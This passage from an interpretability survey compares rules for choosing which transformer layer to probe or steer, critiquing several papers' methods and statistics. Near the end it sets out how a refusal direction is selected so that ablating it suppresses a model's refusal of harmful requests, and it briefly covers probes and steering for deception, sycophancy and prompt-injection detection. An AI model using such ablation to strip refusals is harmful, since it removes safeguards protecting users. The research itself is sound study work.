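| Validation AUROC | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.890 |
| Shifted AUROC | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The highest validation score is 0.915, at layer 24. Under the one-standard-error rule, any layer that scores at least 0.915 − 0.012 = 0.903 qualifies, and the earliest such layer is 16. For the Earliest Informative Layer, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.415 = 0.894, which again gives layer 16. A relative depth of 60% corresponds to layer 16.8, and the nearest probed layer is 16.

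| Rule | Layer chosen | Validation AUROC | Shifted AUROC | Loss on shifted data compared with the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest validation score | 24 | 0.915 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| One standard error | 16 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Earliest Informative Layer | 16 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 60% relative depth | 16 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Best shifted score | 16 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0 |

Layer 16 scores 0.010 lower on familiar data and 0.12 higher on shifted data. Out of 100 random pairs of one positive and one negative example, it ranks about one more pair wrongly on familiar data and 12 fewer on shifted data.

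The small loss on familiar data may be real. The standard error of 0.012 applies to each layer's score separately, but the layers share the same validation texts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between two layers is $0.012\sqrt{2 \times 0.1}$, or about 0.005, so layer 24's lead of 0.010 is nearly two standard errors. Using the one-standard-error rule means accepting a small, possibly real loss to get an earlier layer. Someone who is sure the data will never shift could reasonably choose layer 24.

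Four of the rules pick the same layer in this example, but small changes would make them pick different ones. With four times as many validation examples, the standard error would fall to 0.006 and the threshold would rise to 0.909. If the scores stayed the same, the one-standard-error rule would then pick layer 20, which scores 0.83 on shifted data, while the Earliest Informative Layer would still be 16. If word cues instead raised layer 12's validation score to 0.895, the Earliest Informative Layer would be 12, which scores 0.78 on shifted data. The one-standard-error rule, with its original threshold of 0.903, would still pick layer 16. If the same scores came from a 40-layer model, the 60% depth rule would pick layer 24, which does 0.12 worse on shifted data.

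## Choosing a layer from the geometry of the activations

The rules so far choose a layer from probe scores or fix its depth in advance. Other methods use the geometry of the activations: how far apart two classes of text lie, where a concept's direction stops turning, or how many dimensions the activations occupy. Such a method is worth using if it picks better layers than a fixed relative depth, which requires no labels or computation, or if it matches a validated sweep with fewer labels or less computation. Geometric Evolution Maps, the most thoroughly tested of these methods, picked layers that did no better than others at a similar depth. Most of the other proposals don't include that comparison.

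### Geometric Evolution Maps

*Geometric Evolution Maps*, by James Henry, builds on the idea that a direction is unreliable while it is still rotating, so a researcher should wait until it settles. The method starts with labelled pairs of texts and computes a separation score at every layer:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu^+_\ell - \mu^-_\ell \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+_\ell + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-_\ell\right)}}$$

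The numerator is the distance between the class means. The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ in the denominator adds up the variance of every coordinate within a class, so the score is high when the classes are far apart compared with their overall spread.

The method then divides the model's depth into regions. Each sufficiently prominent peak of $S(\ell)$ gets its own region, and the boundaries fall at the low points between peaks, so the regions together cover every layer. The concept's direction at a region's last layer is the "settled" direction, and the layer after that is the "handoff" layer:

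$$L_H = \min(\text{end} + 1,\; N - 1)$$

for a model whose $N$ layers are numbered from 0. Suppose a 32-layer model has peaks at layers 9 and 24, with a low point at layer 15. The first region runs from layer 0 to layer 15, and its handoff layer is 16. The second runs to layer 31, the last in the model, so its handoff layer is also 31. The deepest region always ends at the final layer, whether or not the direction has stopped turning there.

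This procedure does not check that the direction has settled. Henry described a threshold on the speed of rotation in version 1 of the paper (May 2026), but acknowledged in version 2 (August 2026) that the software never contained one.

A high separation score doesn't guarantee an accurate probe either, because the score includes variance in every direction, and only variance along the probe's direction affects its accuracy. Suppose the class means are 10 apart at each of two layers. At the first, all 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 1, so the score is 10/64, or 0.16, but there is so little noise along the concept direction that the AUROC is practically 1. At the second, the total variance is only 100, but 25 of it lies along the concept direction. The score is about six times higher, at 1, but the AUROC is only 0.92.

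Henry applied the method to 17 concepts in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. This gave 493 concept-model pairs, with an average of 2.21 regions each. The earlier average absolute cosine of 0.285 between the two ends of a region comes from these pairs, and the value was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them.

The number of regions depends on default settings in the software, such as how prominent a peak must be, and Henry did not test how sensitive the results are to these settings. Narrow regions tend to have higher cosines, so settings that divide the layers into more regions would raise the average cosine without any change in the model. The weighting also changes the average, from 0.285 when each concept-model pair counts equally to 0.342 when each region does.

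The evidence that directions settle is weaker than the evidence that they rotate. A direction that had stopped turning would be nearly the same at the region's last layer and at the handoff layer. In the 598 regions that end before the final layer, the absolute cosine between the two averaged 0.828, a turn of about 34 degrees in one step. (In the other 493 regions the two layers are the same, so the cosine is 1 by definition.) Directions do turn more slowly at this step than inside regions, with an average $1 - |\cos|$ of 0.172 compared with 0.295 per layer. But 34 degrees is more than the roughly 27 degrees per layer that Gangloff's mathematical concept directions turned, which is already too much to count as settled.

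### Handoff layers, peak layers and depth

Henry tested the handoff layers with directional ablation. One run removed the settled direction at every region's handoff layer. The other removed the direction found at each region's peak of $S(\ell)$, also at the peak layer. The better run was the one that left less class separation at the model's final layer. Ablating at the handoff layers was better in 341 of the 493 pairs (69%), and for most concepts in 21 of the 29 models. In a subset of 391 pairs, it left about 8 percentage points less of the original separation on average.

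Removing the concept direction at the handoff layers reduced separation by an average of 66.3%, while removing random directions there reduced it by 0.07%, so the direction itself matters. This is little evidence about which layer to choose, though, because both runs in the main test removed concept directions.

Every layer after an ablation can add new differences between the classes. A handoff layer is never earlier than its region's peak, so ablating at the handoff leaves no more layers to restore the separation before it is measured at the end of the network. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a class difference of length 1 in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the spread within classes stays constant. The final difference is then $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$. If an ablation after 20 layers removes all the accumulated difference, the remaining 12 layers add back $\sqrt{12}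 \approx 3.46$, or 61% of the original. An ablation after 28 layers leaves $\sqrt{4} = 2$, or 35%. The later ablation looks much better, although the direction is still turning almost as fast there (by 11 degrees a layer instead of 13).

A fair test therefore compares handoff layers with other layers at the same depth. Henry reported such a comparison in version 1, where the handoff layers had an advantage of 32.5 percentage points. But the control run ablated only one layer, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff layer, while the handoff run ablated a layer in every region. When Henry reran that design, the handoff run ablated an average of 2.57 layers, the deepest at about 96% of the model's depth, and the control run ablated one layer at about 36%.

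For version 2, Henry gave every region its own control layer. Handoff layers then outperformed their controls in only 263 of the 493 pairs (53%), which was not significantly different from chance in a test across models (p = 0.46).

This result depends slightly on which models are included. In two GPT-2 models, ablation at the handoff layers often increased separation, and in the two Gemma-2 models, 250 pairs of texts were too few to give a stable direction. Without those four models, handoff layers did better in 61% of the comparisons, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Henry tried eight combinations of model sets and statistical tests, and only one gave a p-value below 0.05.

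The control is also imperfect. A region that ends at the final layer has no later layer to serve as a control, so Henry used a layer inside the region, slightly before the handoff layer. This should have favored the handoff layers, by the argument from depth, but they still did not clearly outperform the controls.

The control weakens the case for waiting until a direction settles before extracting it, which the comparison with peak layers had suggested. Other layers at a similar depth did about as well, so the simpler explanation is that later ablation suppresses more of the separation measured at the end. This fits another of Henry's experiments, in which ablating at one handoff layer at a time in three models had the largest effect at the deepest one in 40 of 42 cases. All these experiments measured separation in the activations, not changes in what the models wrote.

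In version 2, Henry withdraws the claims that the control confirmed a benefit from settling and that a settled direction stays stable through the rest of the network. Henry also drops a reported difference between two attention designs, a supposed threshold in model size, and a claim, made without measurement, that the paper's method was better than principal component analysis. When Henry compared the two methods, they were nearly equivalent.

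Henry compared detection at the handoff and peak layers on six of the models, keeping the estimator fixed, and found little difference on average. The average AUROC difference was 0.0055 for difference-in-means directions and less than 0.0001 for principal component analysis, and both confidence intervals included zero. The choice of estimator mattered more. At the same layer, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.998 and difference in means 0.965, with most of the gap coming from a minority of difficult cases.

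The method doesn't save anything over a validated sweep, because it already requires labelled pairs and a direction at every layer. Holding back some of the pairs and scoring each layer's direction on them would give an accuracy curve with almost no extra computing. Henry did not compare handoff layers with the winner of such a sweep or with a fixed depth. The closest test compared them with randomly chosen layers in 13 models, and handoff layers beat the typical random choice in 169 of 221 cases. Random layers are probably shallower on average, so depth could also explain that result. The choice of handoff layer is also unstable. In a separate check on eight models, two random halves of the text pairs gave the same handoff layer only 55% of the time.

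### The entropy of a prompt

A method that needs no labels would have a clearer use. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measure how evenly a prompt's token vectors spread over different directions. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which measure how much of the vectors' squared length lies along each principal direction. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ as the share of direction $i$, the entropy of order $\alpha$ is

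$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^\alpha, \qquad S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where the second expression is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the version they mostly use. The exponential of $S_1$ gives an effective number of directions. Four equal shares give 4, and shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

Skean and colleagues tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classifying texts, clustering them and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains between 2% and 16%. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a similar gain of at least 2% in three models. These gains are for the best layer, found by testing all of them, so they don't measure how well entropy predicts the best layer.

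In Pythia, a family of models that predict text from left to right, entropy dips in the middle layers, where the vectors also do best on the tasks. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Skean and colleagues recommend using the layer with the lowest entropy, which they say gives a gain of 5–10% without any training. The baseline is apparently the final layer. They also recommend testing layers between 20% and 70% of the depth. A fixed layer in the middle of that range might capture much of the same gain, but they do not report how it compares.

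The rule is unlikely to work for every model. Entropy stays high across the layers of BERT, which reads text in both directions, and changes fairly little across those of Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Even in a left-to-right transformer, entropy can be only loosely related to performance. *Does Representation Matter?* reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and performance on a broad knowledge test in Llama3-8B. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, entropy accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance.

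A single token can also cause a dip. The formula doesn't rescale the token vectors, so a long one dominates the eigenvalues. For example, 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length have 20 effective directions, but making one of them 20 times longer cuts the number to about 1.4, even though the other 19 haven't changed. The measure also uses no labels, so for a given set of texts it selects the same layer for every concept a researcher might want to detect.

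### Peaks in intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A curled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimate it from the distances between neighbouring activations. For each point $i$, they divide the distance to its $2k$-th nearest neighbour by the distance to its $k$-th:

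$$\mu_i = \frac{r_{i,2k}}{r_{i,k}}$$

In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius by roughly $2^{1/d}$. That is a factor of 2 on a line and only 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely under the density

$$f(\mu) \propto \frac{d}{\mu}\;\mu^{-dk}\,\big(1 - \mu^{-d}\big)^{k-1}$$

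The omitted constant depends only on $k$, so it doesn't affect the estimate. For $k = 1$, the estimate reduces to $\hat d = n / \sum_i \log \mu_i$ for $n$ points.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to the last token of 20-token passages in five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens, with a clear peak across roughly layers 7 to 20 in four of the models and 17 to 23 in OPT-6.7B. When they shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer.

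They then trained probes at every layer to detect errors of grammar and meaning, such as two swapped words, and linear classifiers to detect toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy generally reached its highest level within the peak and stayed high afterwards. The peak therefore marks roughly where accuracy levels off, but it doesn't identify the best layer from there on. They suggest using the peak to choose layers for fine-tuning, but they did not test it as a rule for choosing which layer to probe.

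Choosing a fixed depth would have found the peak just as well. In a 32-layer model, 60% of the depth is about layer 18 or 19, which is inside the peak in all five models.

Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, offer independent evidence that the peak in intrinsic dimension is meaningful. They used each layer's activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to language, and prediction quality correlated with intrinsic dimension at 0.85. In one model both peaked at layer 13. The peak in dimension reached that layer only during training, so the architecture alone doesn't determine its location.

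The entropy rule selects the layer with the lowest entropy and the dimension rule selects the one with the highest intrinsic dimension, yet both point to the middle of Pythia models. These results are compatible because entropy is computed across the tokens within one prompt, and intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of many prompts. But both measures may mostly be finding the middle of the model, which the layer numbers already give. How the dimension is measured also matters. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier work on image and protein models, which averaged over tokens, found meaning emerging where the dimension falls, not where it peaks.

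### Modelling separability across layers

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, use labels but try to train fewer probes. Their probes are small neural networks that flag invented names, dates and citations token by token. They define a layer's separability as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between its activations on real and on hallucinated content:

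$$S_\ell = D_{KL}\big(p(h_\ell \mid \text{real}) \,\|\, p(h_\ell \mid \text{hallucinated})\big)$$

They then give each layer a utility

$$U(\ell) = w\,\tilde A(\ell) - (1-w)\,\tilde{\mathcal L}(\ell)$$

where $\tilde A$ is the probe's performance, $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ is the model's error in predicting ordinary text once the probe is attached, and $w$ sets the balance. Both quantities are on a scale from 0 to 1.

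Liang and Wang use Bayesian optimization to find the layer with the highest utility. They start with three random layers, then try five more. To pick each new layer, they fit a smooth curve with error bars to the utilities of the layers tried so far and choose the layer with the largest expected improvement. They report layer 22 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers.

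Separability plays a smaller part in the algorithm than the theory suggests. The algorithm trains and tests each probe instead of predicting its performance from $S_\ell$. It uses $S_\ell$ only to estimate the error on ordinary text, and this estimate rises with $S_\ell$. When the probes at two layers perform equally well, the algorithm therefore ranks the less separable layer higher.

Training eight probes instead of 32 is useful when each probe takes a lot of compute, but a fair comparison would be with eight evenly spaced layers. With probes at layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 30, every layer of a 32-layer model is within two layers of a tested one, which would usually be close enough on a plateau. Liang and Wang report no comparison with evenly spaced layers, a full sweep, or their own default of 95% depth. They prove that a related form of search approaches the best layer as the number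 of trials increases without limit, but a full sweep tests every layer in 32 trials.

Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, choose a layer separately for each concept, according to how informative and how regular the layer's representations are with respect to that concept. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so across all the tokens together, a later layer can't contain information about the input that an earlier one lacked. A pure measure of information would therefore never rank a later layer above an earlier one, even if the concept had become much easier to read there. A second criterion can take that ease into account.

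Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on several networks and datasets. The method scores each layer against a particular concept, so it should be compared with a validated sweep across layers on the same labelled examples. Linear probes take little compute to train, so a method that only matched the sweep would be of little use unless it needed fewer labels.

### An equal-cost comparison

On ordinary text classification, a fixed depth is hard to improve on. Odonnat and colleagues' rule of probing at 60% of the depth already captured 86% of the possible gain over the final layer, so a geometric rule could have added at most the other 14%. A geometric rule could help more in prompt-injection detection, where the best layers ranged from 6% to 99% of the depth. But a curve of entropy or intrinsic dimension doesn't show which texts contain an injection, so its minimum or peak would fall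 at the best layer only by coincidence.

Geometry is most likely to help when labels are scarce. With 20 positive and 20 negative validation examples, the estimated AUROC of a probe whose true AUROC is 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a sweep can easily select a layer that is several points worse than the best. Choosing a layer from the geometry of unlabelled text avoids that noise, although using a fixed depth does too.

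A useful experiment would therefore vary the number of labelled examples from a few dozen to several hundred, use each method to choose a layer, and score the chosen layers on new data from a different source. A search that trains eight probes should be compared with eight probes at evenly spaced layers, and a method that uses labelled pairs to find regions should be compared with a sweep that uses the same pairs. Henry, Skean and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Liang and Wang report no such experiment.

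## Choosing a layer for steering or ablation

A probe's score at a layer depends only on what the model has computed up to that point, whereas the effect of steering there also depends on how the remaining layers process the change. The layer where a probe scores highest can therefore be a poor place to intervene, so choosing a layer for steering requires measuring the effect of steering, or something that reliably predicts it.

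### Why a readable layer may not steer

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream partway through the model. The stream carries $\delta$ to the end, where the unembedding converts it into a change in the logits. This direct effect favours roughly the same tokens at every position, regardless of the text. It may be enough to turn "London" into "Paris". A cheerful tone or a refusal requires different words at different points, so it depends on an indirect effect, in which later attention and feed-forward blocks change their outputs in response to $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ after the last layer has no indirect effect because no blocks remain.

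Later blocks may also make no use of $\delta$, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. At an early layer, many blocks remain, but the model may not have formed the concept yet, and the direction found there may reflect little more than the presence of particular words.

It also matters which tokens the researcher steers. If they steer a passage and the answer comes after it, only attention can carry the change to the answer. Once the last attention block that does so has run, steering the passage has no effect on the answer, however strong the steering is.

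Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, combine readability and remaining depth in a simple formula:

$$\text{steer}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\, A(\ell) - \theta) \times \max(0,\, \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau)$$

Here $A(\ell)$ is probe accuracy at layer $\ell$, $\theta$ is the accuracy needed before steering works, $\ell_{\max}$ is the last layer, and $\tau$ is the number of later layers that steering needs. For example, in a 30-layer model, numbered from 0, with $\theta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0$, if probe accuracy is 0.70 at layer 14, 0.80 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, the products are 4.5, 3.6 and 0.42. The predicted effect is largest at layer 14, even though the probe is most accurate at layer 28.

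### Reading and steering emotion

Wang and colleagues tested whether the two layers coincide in three "omni-modal" models, which process text, audio and images in one residual stream. They extracted a direction for each emotion at each layer by subtracting the mean activation of neutral samples from that of emotional ones, then removed the two directions in which the whole dataset varied most. During generation, they added the resulting vector, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. They measured the steering effect as the rise in the probability that a separate emotion classifier assigned to the intended emotion in the generated text.

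| Model | Read-best layer | Relative depth | Steer-best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.54 |

(The depths in this table are layer numbers divided by the number of the last layer, counting from 0.)

In all three models, the layer where probe accuracy is highest is 7 to 10 layers away from the layer where steering works best. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to call this a dissociation if the gap was at least five layers or if the correlation between the probing and steering curves was below 0.30. The gaps met the first criterion, but the correlations were 0.36 to 0.55, so probe accuracy was still somewhat informative about where steering works.

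They call the best depth for steering an "architectural invariant" and recommend steering at about 0.5 to 0.75 of the depth. Three models are weak evidence for that. Their best steering depths span 0.26 of the network. In Qwen that is seven layers, the same as the gap between its best layer for reading and its best layer for steering. Three depths drawn at random from the whole network would fall within a range that narrow about 17% of the time.

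The headline result is that steering was 26 times stronger in the recommended zone than at the read-best layer. It comes from Qwen, with joy as the target and 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Rise in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. With a single layer in each case, the ratio is about 7, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. That ratio is also poorly determined, because its denominator is indistinguishable from zero. The location of the effect is better supported than its size. A sweep of all 28 layers, with 100 generated texts per layer for each emotion and strength, found that the best single layer was 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness,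 with almost no effect from layer 25 on. At these layers, the rise was 0.194 for joy, 0.079 for anger and 0.040 for sadness.

The effect did not replicate on MiniCPM. Steering four of its layers towards joy raised the score by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, compared with 0.415 for Phi-4. MiniCPM's steer-best layer may therefore be the highest point of a nearly flat, noisy curve. The formula above also failed on this model, predicting layer 10 instead of 19. It predicted Qwen's peak exactly and missed Phi-4's by one layer, but Wang and colleagues fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately to each model, and two adjustable parameters can easily match one peak.

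The definition of "read-best" also widens the gap between Qwen's read-best and steer-best layers. Layer 27 is where probes trained on audio and images worked best on text, which measures transfer between media rather than ordinary detection. Probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its peak at layer 20, the steer-best layer, so choosing the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would have found a good place to steer.

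Wang and colleagues infer that steering works in layers where the model represents the emotion but the output words are not yet fixed, and that late steering fails because it comes after that point. Under the logit lens, the word for the intended emotion ranked around ten-thousandth in Qwen's vocabulary until layer 23, then jumped to the top. This order of events fits their account, but no experiment changed the layer at which the words are fixed to see whether the best layer for steering changed too.

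### Speech models

A layer that works well for reading a concept sometimes also works well for steering it. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech-recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They shifted the activations of the higher-error group towards those of a lower-error group, one layer at a time, and measured the change in word error rate.

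In Whisper, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy for a speaker's sex and the benefit of steering was 0.004. The probe did best at layer 9 of 24, and steering did best at layer 23. In HuBERT, the correlation for age was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. Noise could easily change which layer ranks first, because steering never lowered the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points in the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues retested. The significance test for HuBERT also treats layers as interchangeable, but probe accuracy and steering benefit probably both change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves correlate by chance more often than such a test accounts for.

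### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes choosing the layer with the logit lens instead of a trained probe. The method, the Linear Accessibility Profile, uses prompts whose correct answer is a single token, such as "2 + 5 =" or "Paris is the capital of", and takes three measurements at each layer.

The main one, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The second, $A_{\text{mlp}}$, is the same share after a small trained neural network has adjusted the activation. The difference between them, the probe gap, indicates how much of the answer is present in a form that the model's output step can't yet use. The third measurement, $\lambda$, is the average change in the logits per unit of a small random push:

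$$\lambda(\ell) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lVert f(h_\ell + \alpha\epsilon_k) - f(h_\ell)\rVert}{\alpha}$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the model, each $\epsilon_k$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\alpha$ is 1% of the activation's length.

For 831 arithmetic prompts on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, the profile was:

| Layer | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
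| $A_{\text{lin}}$ | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.264 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 0.643 | 0.573 |
| $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | 0.868 | 0.898 | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.886 | 0.880 | 0.850 |
| $\lambda$ | 958 | 880 | 807 | 699 | 583 | 415 | 1,469 |

At layer 19, the adjusting network recovered 87% of the answers, while the logit lens recovered none. The logit lens performed best at layer 23, so the method selects that layer.

To test the recommendation, Billa took the mean activation of prompts whose answer was "9" and subtracted the mean activation of prompts with other answers. He added the difference to the activations of the other prompts and measured how much the probability of "9" rose. The rise was largest at layer 23, where it was 0.130. The next table shows the result of each selection rule for all five types of prompt, as a share of the largest effect at any layer.

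| Prompts | Largest effect | Highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Highest $A_{\text{lin}}$, final layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.1% | 100% | 79% | 40% |

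Trained probes were a poor guide to which layer to steer. They classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, including the first, yet steering in early layers had no effect. With 2,304 coordinates and a few hundred prompts, a probe can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups. On arithmetic, however, steering at the layer selected by the probe achieved 87% of the best effect.

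Layers chosen with the logit lens produced at least 99.7% of the best effect for four types of prompt, but only 0.1% for geography, where the method selected the final layer. Excluding that layer, which Billa regards as anomalous, corrects the choice for geography. However, steering at the second-to-last layer works almost as well and requires no measurement. Two of the successes also rest on very little data, with only three prompts for the analogy target and four for the word-change target.

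The profile is more useful for predicting whether a concept can be steered at all. Across 24 pairs of opposites, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid, the rank correlation between the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 or more in the other three.

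Odd and even numbers are an exception. In Gemma, $A_{\text{lin}}$ for this pair reached 0.27, but steering had almost no effect. When Billa applied the output step to the steering vector, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above the target. The logit lens can therefore detect a concept even when the difference between its class means points in a different direction. Applying the output step to the vector before steering takes little compute and can reveal this mismatch.

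### Windows chosen by measured effect

A more direct method is to steer at every layer and choose where the effect is largest. Bajwa and Poesio did this on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. Then they steered the transcript's tokens and measured the change in the model's preference for "yes" over "no":

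$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD_{\text{steered}} - PD_{\text{off}}}{PD_{\text{on}} - PD_{\text{off}}}$$

$PD$ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over transcripts without the behaviour (off), with it (on), or without it but with steering applied. A score of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the answer as far as the behaviour's presence in the transcript would. Because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, the layers chosen were the five consecutive ones with the highest total score.

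The chosen steering windows were layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two behaviours. The best layer for detecting deception was 12, which is inside its steering window. The best layer for detecting high-stakes situations was 20, ten layers after its window ended, and for the third behaviour it was 19. Bajwa and Poesio searched for these windows using difference-in-means directions, so other kinds of direction might work best at different layers.

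### Why the studies favour different layers

Wang and colleagues found almost no effect in the last few layers, but Billa found the largest effects there and none in the middle layers. Bajwa and Poesio's layer windows are earlier than either.

| Study | Outcome measured | Most effective layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Probability of one next token | 22–24 of 26 | 85–92% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen | Emotion of a generated text | 17–20 of 28 | 61–71% |
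| Bajwa and Poesio | Yes/no judgement of an earlier transcript | 6–15 of 32 | 19–47% |

The outcomes probably explain much of the difference. Billa's outcome is a single known token, so a late push can raise its logit directly. Joy has no single token, and expressing it in a text of up to 80 tokens takes different words at each step, so the push has to come early enough for later blocks to respond to it. Bajwa and Poesio's push has further to travel, because attention must carry it from the transcript to the question that follows.

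Measuring generated text instead of probabilities is at most part of the explanation. Billa also steered prompts about London towards Paris and let the models write freely. With steering at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer left the text unchanged. Steering at a late layer can evidently change generated text when the change depends on a single word.

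Steering the same layers with the same direction can also affect different outcomes differently. When Bajwa and Poesio steered a model towards sycophancy on arithmetic questions, it became less inclined to call a transcript sycophantic, with a score of −0.92. But a judge model rated the replies it wrote under the same steering 9.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, up from about 1. On real conversations, steering towards "high stakes" moved the yes/no answer by more than a full class difference but barely changed the judged text. A layer chosen using one outcome may therefore be a bad choice for another.

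This explanation remains untested, because the studies also differ in model, concept, steering strength and extraction method. An experiment could settle it by steering one model along one set of directions at every layer and scoring both the next token and the full text. Until someone does that, it makes sense to choose the layer using the outcome that matters in the application.

### Selecting a refusal direction

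The best-known procedure of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed a difference between harmful and harmless requests at every layer and at several token positions after the request. Each of these vectors was a candidate, and they scored it on held-out prompts in three ways:

- The bypass score is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests after ablation of the candidate, so lower is better.
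- The induce score is its tendency to refuse harmless requests after addition of the candidate, and it must be above zero.
- The KL score measures how much ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests, and it must be below 0.1.

Among the candidates that met these conditions, they chose the one with the lowest bypass score. They also excluded the last 20% of layers, because a direction from there might suppress refusal only by blocking words such as "sorry", and they wanted one that affected the decision to refuse. In Gemma-2-2B, the same rule would exclude every layer that worked best in Billa's experiments, which aimed only to change a word.

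For ablation, this procedure chooses the layer that a direction comes from, not the layer at which to remove it. Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer, so later blocks couldn't write it back. But if the refusal direction rotates across layers, a later layer can still represent refusal along a different direction. When a direction is ablated at only one layer, later layers can also rebuild the difference between the classes. Ablating at a deeper layer leaves fewer layers to rebuild it, so depth alone could account for the apparent success of handoff layers.

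### Choosing layers from class separation

*LayerNavigator* (Sun et al., 2025) scores each layer on discriminability, which is how well the steering direction separates the two classes, and consistency, which is how closely the directions from individual pairs of examples align with it. Both are computed from activations already collected to build the steering vectors, so the score requires no steering runs. But because these activations are recorded before any intervention, a layer can score well on both measures even if the direction has no effect on later blocks. A high score is therefore a reason to try a layer, but it isn't evidence that steering there works.

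Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a sign test. They first pick one global direction $\hat d$, the layer direction with the highest average cosine to those of all the other layers. They then project both class means onto it and steer only at layers where the projections have opposite signs:

$$(\mu^+_\ell \cdot \hat d)\,(\mu^-_\ell \cdot \hat d) < 0$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in the early layers, had opposite signs in the middle layers, and were still separated, but less strongly, in the late layers.

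The test depends on where zero lies. Class means of +1 and −1 pass, while means of +3 and +1 fail, although the classes are equally far apart. A component that every text shares can therefore exclude a layer that separates the classes well. A layer can also fail because of drift, when the concept has rotated away from the global direction but the layer's own direction would have worked.

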